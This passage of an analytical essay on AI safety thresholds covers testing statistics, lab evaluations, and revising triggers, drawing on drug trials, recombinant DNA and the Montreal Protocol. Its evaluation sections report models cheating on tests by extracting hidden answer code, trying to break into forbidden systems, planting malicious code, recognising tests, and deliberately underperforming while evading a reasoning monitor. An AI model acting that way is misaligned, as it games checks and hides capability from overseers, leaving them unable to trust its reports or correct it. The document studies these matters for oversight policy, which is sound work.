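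The safeguards take up computing and staff time at both companies, and they prevent some users from getting useful answers. Anthropic runs classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, and more powerful ones that search afterwards for attempts to get round the safeguards. It exempts some users from the blocking, which reduces the burden on legitimate biologists. OpenAI trained its system to refuse suspicious requests and sends some of them to experts for review. Anthropic had also spent resources on preparation. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began work on the standard while its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still did not need it.

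Suppose, with invented figures, that such safeguards cost 50 million a year and would avert half of a 200 billion loss. They would break even if the probability of that loss were 0.05 per cent a year. Neither company's tests could plausibly have shown that the risk was lower than that, and the later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues has not shown it either. Both decisions therefore look reasonable on the evidence available in 2025, provided that the safeguards worked.

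However, a precautionary rating can last a long time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still describes the High rating in biology as precautionary, more than a year later. One of the tests behind it covers practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI set the threshold at the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent. Astra scored 63 per cent, but it refused many questions. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent.

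Counting refusals this way makes sense if the aim is to rule out a danger, because a model that refuses may still have knowledge that someone could extract. But a model that refused every question would score 100 per cent. Testing a version without refusal training is more informative, and OpenAI did so in its tests for the next level up.

### Testing more than once

Developers test a model many times during training, and each test is another chance to be wrong. Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a drug trial before it has finished. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers check the data each time results come in for another fifth of the patients, stopping as soon as a result is significant at the 5 per cent level. They have about a 14 per cent chance of declaring that the drug has an effect. With five separate trials, the chance of at least one such false positive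 would be 23 per cent. The chance is lower in a single trial because each check includes all the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree.

In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a remedy in which researchers demand extremely strong evidence at the first look and relax the standard as data accumulate. For five equally spaced looks and a total false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the difference between the groups at look *k* must exceed 2.04 × √(5/*k*) standard errors.

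| Look | Share of the data | Standard errors needed | Equivalent significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

A difference of 2.5 standard errors at the second look would end the trial under the ordinary standard of 1.96, but not under this one. The researchers lose very little by taking the extra looks, because the final standard is only slightly stricter than usual.

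Many large trials also have an independent monitoring board, usually made up of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the drug. The board sees the results while the trial is running, but the company and the treating doctors generally do not. The researchers write the stopping boundaries into the trial's plan beforehand, and the board recommends whether to continue. It can also consider things the boundaries leave out, such as an unexpected side effect.

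An AI developer that wants to release a model has the opposite temptation, which is to keep testing until a result shows the model to be below the trigger. If the model is exactly at the trigger and each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing it to be below, a developer that runs five tests with fresh tasks has a 23 per cent chance of at least one favourable result. To prevent this, the developer could fix the number of tests in advance, report all of them, and let outsiders hold the results, as a monitoring board does.

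It is also safer to stop testing when the estimate is precise than when the answer is favourable. *Optimal stopping* describes a tool, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), that works this way. It keeps testing where the estimate is uncertain and stops where it is precise or stable enough, whichever side of a trigger the estimate is on. *Knowing When to Stop* reports that, in a representative test of 200 questions with ten attempts at each, the method cut the 2,000 planned trials by 57 to 97 per cent, leaving between 60 and 860. The method is more cautious with weak models, where a rare success matters most.

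### Models that slip through

Stricter standards of proof reduce false alarms but make missed harms more likely. Suppose ten models are past a threshold and a test catches 80 per cent of such models. The chance of catching all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, so there is an 89 per cent chance of missing at least one. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the test would have to catch 99.5 per cent of models past the threshold.

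Developers can run several tests and act if any is positive. Two independent tests that each catch 80 per cent will together catch 96 per cent, which lowers the chance of missing at least one of the ten to 34 per cent. A third such test lowers it to 8 per cent. But if each test has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, three tests will wrongly flag about 14 per cent of safe models.

In practice, the tests are unlikely to be independent. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that a model's measured capability changes when testers let it use more compute on a task. The institute had already found that tests with a fixed compute budget can systematically underestimate newer models, so three tests with the same budget may all miss the same danger.

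The right balance between false alarms and missed warnings depends on the harm. The 5 per cent standard in medicine protects patients from useless drugs, and if a trial misses a good drug, researchers can usually test it again. When a trigger protects a fixed line, there may be no second chance after a missed warning, so it makes sense to accept more false alarms.

### When the scoring decides the result

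METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the scoring. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the testers used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

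GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR (2026) had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
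| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

In the earlier illustration, the developer had to start building a safeguard when the measured result reached 22 hours, and the model became dangerous at 100. At 11.3 hours, the developer would do nothing yet. At 71 hours, the developer would be well behind schedule, and at 270 the model would already be dangerous.

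Each way of scoring cheating has a drawback. Marking it as failure can understate a model's ability, since breaking into a test takes some skill and the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Marking it as success overstates the model's ability, because copying an answer doesn't show that the model can do several days' work. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

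METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and other test scores supplied by OpenAI. It therefore did not believe that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This was probably the best available judgement, but an argument from the trend is weakest when a model's abilities jump suddenly, which is also when a trigger matters most.

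A shortage of hard tasks makes such problems worse. OpenAI retired two older hacking tests before it assessed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because recent models had done too well on them. On ExploitBench, which asks models to attack 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, Astra scored 100 per cent even at the lowest effort level OpenAI tried. That score partly reflected memory, because in one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and got in through a different one it recalled.

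Models that recognise tests also make it harder to judge whether a trigger has been reached. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, spent three days testing Astra for deception and sabotage. In 41 per cent of samples at one effort setting, and 51 per cent at the highest, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rate of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence either way.

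A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85 to 69 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of its deliberate mistakes, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed. The experiment shows only that Astra can underperform when told to, but it makes a low score weaker evidence that a model is below a trigger.

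### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

In August 2026, OpenAI had to judge whether Astra's hacking ability had reached Critical, the highest level in the company's safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks that exploit them, all without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

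On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal testing, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that it had not yet classified the model. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still referred only to "preliminary evidence". On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the model met the threshold.

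OpenAI had collected better evidence in the meantime. Astra might have memorized the flaws in ExploitBench, so the company built a similar test from 20 newer flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI's experts also had Astra try to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

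The security company Irregular tested Astra separately on real software and devices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws, including some in a database system and a mobile device. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra broke into a browser's JavaScript engine, but the testers had switched off the sandbox, a barrier that normally contains such attacks.

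Astra may have failed in Irregular's tests only because it lacked time or help, so those results do not refute OpenAI's, which came from letting Astra run up to 64 helper agents at once. Even so, a browser and an operating system are only two systems, and the first condition requires "many". In another internal test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets, mostly through unknown flaws, but OpenAI relies on further layers of protection behind that software. The rating therefore involved some judgement about how far the results would generalise.

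OpenAI seems to have been right to lean towards caution in that judgement. It had already started strengthening its safeguards when it could not rule out the Critical level, so the later declaration probably added little further burden. The company did warn users that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including some unrelated to hacking.

Outside testers were less able to determine whether Astra would attack anything without permission. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into forbidden systems in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, Astra tried to plant malicious code in software that other people use in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In September, AISI reported that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models,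 the reverse of the ranking in OpenAI's tests.

AISI could not tell whether Astra would behave the same way outside a simulation, because the model often suspected that its surroundings were not real. The institute also did not complete its planned tests of how well people could monitor Astra during long tasks, and it made no overall claim about this. The outside evidence pointed to a large increase in hacking ability, but because of these gaps it could not establish that Astra was safe to release.

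### Two thresholds for weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models* defines CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-1 covers known weapons, while CB-2 covers new ones. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as also having CB-1 capabilities and gave it the same protections as Opus 5.

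Anthropic seems to apply a different burden of proof to each threshold. It can treat a model as having CB-1 capabilities without proving that it has them, and a false alarm does fairly little harm because the safeguards already exist. For CB-2, it has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, and that has become harder. In June, it judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That much doubt would probably have been enough to activate the next level of safeguards under the rule Anthropic applied to Opus 4.

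Whether a model has reached CB-2 also depends on how the threshold is defined. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier wording focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new wording requires a model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers seems closer to the old threshold than to the new one. The new wording appeared in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.8 in May, before Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5, so the public record doesn't suggest that the company changed the definition to fit that result.

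Outsiders have limited ways to check the judgement. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for a later model, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic also placed below CB-2. It criticised the reliance on labour-intensive evaluations and knew of no automated CB-2 test newer than one from May 2026. Human trials may well be the better measure of a model's usefulness to experts, but outsiders cannot easily repeat them.

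### Signs of a bad judgement

A company can reach the right decision through a poor process. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under ASL-3 but argued that the company's process was breaking down and was not on track to be reliable for Opus 5. People assessing the process can look for three problems.

One problem is a *scoring rule chosen after the result*. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a company free to choose among METR's three rules could have justified almost any response. METR published the results under its usual rule and the alternatives, so readers could see how much the choice mattered. Testers sometimes have good reasons to change a test afterwards. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because some versions of the model had worked out, from the name of a setting, that each question had exactly one right answer. It still reported Astra's score,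 which was far below the old threshold, so readers can check that the model would not have reached the threshold if OpenAI had kept the test.

Another problem is the *lack of an outside check*. ailabwatch complained in *ChatGPT Agent* that nobody outside OpenAI could disprove a claim that the company had met its own security standard. An outside evaluation can also be less independent than it looks. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

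Anthropic (2025) went further by including METR's review alongside its own argument in a trial report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The final version came more than nine weeks after the cut-off for evidence, whereas OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after its first warning. A review that slow would have to begin well before a planned release.

The last is that *nobody has stated which result would count as reaching the level*. OpenAI did state this for four tests of whether Astra could help experts design new biological threats. The thresholds are preliminary, and OpenAI set them partly by consulting outside experts.

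| What the model had to predict | Score that would count | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered viral shells assemble | 0.60 or more | 0.53 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 or more | 0.40 |
| Which coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 or more | 0.45 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria will evolve | 9.40 or less | 12.58 |

A critic can argue that 0.60 is too high for the first test and see that a threshold of 0.50 would have reversed the result. The same document's text on AI self-improvement does not give the threshold for High. It reports that Astra solved 78 per cent of a set of research-debugging problems and that this was below the threshold, so a reader cannot tell from that passage whether Astra missed it by one point or by twenty.

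## Revising a trigger as evidence grows

A trigger eventually becomes wrong if nobody revises it. California kept the same lead limits for more than 45 years while doctors learned that smaller amounts do harm. A fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. But if the people in charge move a trigger whenever somebody reaches it, it restrains nobody. Outsiders can find it hard to tell a good revision from a bad one, because the people in charge say they have learned something in both cases.

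As evidence came in, biologists loosened their rules for genetic engineering because it pointed to safety, and governments tightened the ozone treaty because it pointed to harm. Both revisions had critics, but they left a public record of the evidence and who made the decision.

### Loosening the rules for recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the resulting "recombinant DNA" in bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, but postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

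In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. They had no evidence that such experiments had harmed anyone, but the pause held up little research because few laboratories could yet do the work. The letter also called for an international meeting to decide what should come next.

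About 140 scientists held that meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical protection, from ordinary good practice (P1) to sealed cabinets and airlocks (P4). Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria, with less than a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving outside the laboratory or passing on the new DNA. The NIH banned a few kinds of experiment, including deliberate release into the environment.

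Evidence of safety then came from several sources. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that adding foreign DNA to K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, would not turn it into an epidemic germ, because it had lost many of the traits a germ needs to live in the gut and cause disease. To test the danger directly, researchers at the NIH put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12 and gave the live bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected.

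The NIH relaxed the guidelines in January 1979, moved most work with K-12 to the lowest level of protection a year later, and replaced the remaining bans with case-by-case review in 1982. That year its advisory committee rejected a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary. Each step was fairly easy to reverse, since the NIH could have restored the stricter rules if laboratory workers had started to fall ill.

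Critics attacked the process from both sides. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought that even the 1976 guidelines were too permissive, because nobody can recall a new form of life. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argued that the scientists had defined the risk narrowly. The Falmouth conclusion was about epidemics, and did not settle whether K-12 might pass its new genes to hardier bacteria or harm the people who worked with it. The NIH researchers did not publish the mouse results until March 1979, two months after the first relaxation. Some purified forms of the viral DNA did infect mice when injected. On the other side, James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm was a mistake.

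Critics also objected that the NIH both paid for the research and regulated it. The 1979 rules partly addressed this by requiring the agency to publish proposed changes and allow at least 30 days for comment. The director also had to find that a change posed no significant risk to health or the environment. About a third of the seats on the enlarged advisory committee went to people with knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes and the environment.

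The strict rules hindered research while they lasted. In 1978, a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to fly to a British military laboratory for its P4 facilities, then discovered that it had cloned rat insulin by mistake. Genentech built the gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, which exempted it from the strictest requirements, and succeeded that summer. Either method would have produced bacteria that made the same hormone. The guidelines depended heavily on where the DNA came from, which proved a poor guide to the danger.

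Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists had done countless recombinant DNA experiments since Asilomar without a reported incident. Loosening the rules therefore looks right in hindsight, though some of the direct evidence meant to inform that decision arrived after it was made.

### Tightening the Montreal Protocol

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would break down high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third in about a decade. According to *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) by Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, the diplomats who negotiated the Montreal Protocol still largely set this "ozone hole" aside because scientists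 did not yet know its cause.

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by the late 1990s. Negotiators expected this target to need correcting, so they scheduled a review for 1990 and at least every four years after that. Expert panels report before each review. Any country can then propose an adjustment, which the secretariat must circulate at least six months before the vote. If governments can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide. That majority originally had to represent at least half of the members' use of the gases. Since the 1990 revision, it has had to include majorities of both the developing and the industrial countries. An adjustment binds every member six months after formal notice, without ratification by each parliament.

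Within two weeks of the signing, scientists who had flown instruments into the ozone hole reported that ozone was scarce where chlorine monoxide, a product of CFC breakdown, was abundant. In March 1988, an international panel reported that ozone had also fallen over the populated northern mid-latitudes, by about 1.7 to 3 per cent since 1969. Calculations also showed that chlorine in the upper atmosphere would keep rising even if every country halved its CFC use. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the phase-out forward.

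| Year | CFC production allowed under the 1987 text | After London (1990) | After Copenhagen (1992) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80% of the 1986 level | 80% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0% |
| 2000 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

From 1994 to 2003, the 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol would have allowed an industrial country to make a total of 6.35 times as much CFC as it made in 1986. The London schedule reduced this total to 2.25 times the 1986 amount, and the Copenhagen schedule reduced it to half the 1986 amount, apart from a few exempted uses. The gases remain in the air for decades, so each year of delay would have had lasting effects.

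Environmental groups had criticised the 1987 cuts as too small. The chairman of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, wrote to American senators in early March 1988 that the science did not show a need for dramatic reductions. Less than three weeks later, after the panel's report, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. India and China objected that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage, and joined only after the London meeting created a fund to pay for substitutes.

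The quick procedure can change the schedule only for gases already on the treaty's list. Adding a gas requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat, and governments did not agree to control them until 2016. So the members could revise the schedule for a listed gas within a few years, but took much longer to start controlling gases for their effect on warming.

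### Anthropic's change of February 2026

AI developers write most of their own triggers, so they also decide when to change them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

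Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, it has strong evidence that all the competitors at that level have contained the risk, and it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies in the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

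| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Do not train or deploy the model | Delay only in the two situations above |
| Lowest threshold for AI research | The model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | The model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Argument that risks from misaligned goals are acceptable | Required at that threshold | Recommended to the industry |
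| Security against theft by states | Required at a higher threshold | Recommended to the industry |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the capability levels had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, so reaching one did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, politicians had turned away from safety and towards competitiveness. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found that stopping the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

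In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI compare the two versions and point out that the old pledge always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version also allowed this if any rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But many people took the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

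Williams and Freund think dropping the pledge makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse. They still take a fairly favourable view. They reason that a company that knows it won't keep a promise does better to say so, and that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could mean a costly pause. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, including on some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund object, however, that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

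The company's explanation accounts well for moving security against states into the recommendations, since one company probably can't achieve that alone. It is less convincing for the lower research threshold. At that threshold, version 2.2 required ordinary ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. A company can write such a case without help from its rivals. It may be unable to make the case convincingly, but the requirement was meant to test whether it could.

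The timing makes this more troubling. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower research threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company removed that threshold 14 days later. It had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 the day it gave that warning, and had promised similar reports for more capable models. These cover much of the same ground, so the safeguards may have changed little in practice. But when a company removes a threshold just as its models approach it, outsiders cannot tell whether it has learned something or found the requirement inconvenient.

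Something similar had happened on a smaller scale in May 2025. Version 2.2 no longer required ASL-3 security to stop any sophisticated insider from stealing a model. The earlier text had made an exception only for insiders compromised by a state. Eight days after the change, Anthropic put its first model under ASL-3. Its stated reason for the change was that novices who want help with a weapon are more likely to trick a model than to steal it. That is plausible, but Anthropic could have made the same argument a year earlier, when it had no model about to come under ASL-3.

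The replacement threshold may soon be within reach. METR found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, which sounds close to two years of progress in one, although the two comparisons may use different baselines. The change still leaves Anthropic free to pause. It added a sentence in April to confirm this, and later delayed a training run.

### OpenAI's rival clause

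In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Rodriguez (2026) treats the clause as a sign that competition is affecting the companies' own rules.

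There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. In an earlier example, a safeguard that cost 50 million a year and averted half of a 200 billion loss broke even if the probability of that loss was 0.05 per cent. If attackers can get the same help from a rival, the safeguard might avert only 5 per cent of the loss, and the break-even probability rises to 0.5 per cent. The safeguard may still be worth having, but the case for it is weaker.

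The argument works only for dangers that a rival's product could pose instead. If a developer's own model might break out of a test and attack another company, a careless competitor does not reduce that danger, and arguably makes it more important to avoid adding a second one. The clause would be safer if OpenAI limited it to misuse by customers.

Such clauses can also compound each other's effects. Suppose two companies with equally strong safeguards each tend to underrate the other's by 10 per cent, because they can see their own precautions but not their rival's. If they take turns matching what they believe the other is doing, safeguards fall to 59 per cent of their original strength after five adjustments, even though both have tried to follow the rule. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival doesn't prevent this unless somebody can compare the two accurately. A body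 with access to both companies could do that, but OpenAI makes the comparison itself.

### Limits that evolve

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a statement that combines a fixed line with movable triggers. OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it "in a way that surrenders humanity's control over its own future". It also wants developers to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and to pass each limit only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The limits can "evolve" as people become more capable and as developers gain confidence in their methods for keeping AI safe, secure and aligned.

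The fixed line has no exception for profit or competition. But it concerns an outcome, whether people keep control, and once they have lost control they may be unable to do anything about the breach. In practice, the movable limits therefore have to provide the protection.

Both of OpenAI's reasons for moving the limits favour loosening them. OpenAI does not mention what should happen if confidence falls, although it says in the same statement that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. If limits can change, it should also be possible to tighten them when a monitoring method stops working.

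A limit defined "relative to people" can also rise because people use AI. Suppose a rule limits AI systems to ten times the speed of a human expert. If AI tools make experts three times as fast, and the rule counts this as growth in human capability, the limit rises to thirty times the experts' original speed without any improvement in safety. Measuring experts' speed without AI tools would prevent this.

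OpenAI wants the criteria for loosening the first limit to focus on whether people can monitor the model. Pachocki had already proposed that developers stay below a limit, measured partly by pretraining loss, until monitoring reached a "concrete milestone". Reuters noted that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it (cited in International Business Times, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, found similar gaps in OpenAI's later statement, which does not give the level of the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a consequence for breaking it.

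A usable milestone might require a monitor to catch every attempt when outside testers tell a model to sabotage 300 tasks and hide what it is doing. If the monitor passes, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 attempts of that kind. Today's monitors would fail badly, judging by how few of Astra's deliberate mistakes OpenAI's monitor caught. A pass would apply only to the model tested, because a more capable successor might hide its intentions better. Developers would therefore have to repeat the test at each limit, and go back below the limit if the monitor failed.

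Confidence is a poor substitute for such a test because the result depends on whose confidence counts. OpenAI accepts that applying the standards will require judgement and says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but it proposes no body to do either. Amodei goes a little further by including outside testing, auditing and embedded evaluators in his outline for legislation. Anthropic also says in its 2026 policy that third parties should eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, but for now both companies make that decision about their own models.

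### Rules for an honest revision

The older cases and the recent ones suggest six rules.

1. *State in advance what evidence would move the trigger, and in which direction.* The Montreal Protocol's members set the dates of their reviews, and the subjects that experts had to cover, before they knew what the experts would find. OpenAI's evolving limits have neither a schedule nor a test.

2. *Give notice.* The NIH allowed at least 30 days for comment from 1979, and the ozone treaty requires six months before a vote and another six before the change takes effect. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect. Thirty days would cost the company little when it wants to loosen a requirement, and it could still tighten one at once.

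3. *Let somebody outside make the decision.* No single CFC producer could change the ozone schedule. The NIH met this rule only partly, because it also funded the research. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust set up to represent the company's public mission. This is better than leaving the decision to the people who launch the models, but the board still belongs to the company.

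4. *Publish the old and new levels side by side.* Anthropic keeps every version on one page and has marked the changes in most of the recent updates, including the May revision of its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. There is no marked-up copy of version 3.0, presumably because the company rewrote nearly everything. For a change that large, a short table of the commitments it dropped, kept and added would have been more useful than a list of edits. Williams and Freund had to work much of this out for themselves.

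5. *Do not let a party change a trigger that it has just reached or is about to reach.* It should carry out the agreed response first and argue for a different level afterwards. Under this rule, Anthropic would have written the case required for its lower research threshold once it could no longer rule the threshold out, and then proposed to remove it. If the level really is wrong, the cost is one unnecessary response, which an outside decision-maker can keep short.

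6. *Be ready to replace the indicator as well as the number.* This is the advice of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned from a group of academics and policy experts after he vetoed SB 1047. The insulin race shows why it matters, since no change to the protection levels would have corrected a rule that looked at the source of the DNA.

The EU's AI Act follows this last piece of advice fairly closely. The European Commission can change the compute threshold for general-purpose models and add other benchmarks and indicators as the technology develops, though the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change. California's SB 53 is more cautious, requiring a state department to review the law's definitions each year and recommend updates, but leaving the decision to the legislature.

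A trigger based on pretraining loss may also need revising. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's loss curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and the company acknowledges that it had little unused text to test on. If developers adopt a limit based on loss and the measure proves unreliable, they will need to replace it without a period in which no limit applies. The simplest way is to keep the old indicator in force until the new one has run alongside it for several models.

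### Should loosening need more evidence than tightening?

Loosening a trigger should not require stronger evidence than tightening it. Many people assume it should, because a mistaken loosening can cause a disaster while a mistaken tightening only wastes money, but the break-even rule already counts that difference. The earlier measure, which cost 2 billion, was worth having at any probability above 2 per cent because the possible loss was so much larger than the cost. Demanding more proof before loosening would count the same danger twice.

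How much evidence it takes to change the decision depends mainly on the current probability. If the probability is now 5 per cent, a study result that is 2.6 times as likely when the threat is not real as when it is will lower it to 2 per cent. If the probability is now 0.5 per cent, raising it to 2 per cent takes a result about four times as likely when the threat is real as when it is not, so in this example tightening needs stronger evidence than loosening.

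Loosening a rule still deserves stricter treatment in some cases, for two reasons. The first is that some loosening can't be undone. A company can restore a relaxed filter on its own servers within hours if misuse increases, so moderate evidence and close monitoring may be enough to justify relaxing it. Published model weights can't be taken back, so publishing them should require much better evidence. The second reason is that the party that wants to loosen a rule often supplies the evidence. Biologists had a stake in the conclusion that K-12 was safe, and AI developers run most of the tests on their own models. A regulator can reasonably discount such results until someone independent has repeated them. It can do the same with evidence for tightening from a competitor who would benefit.

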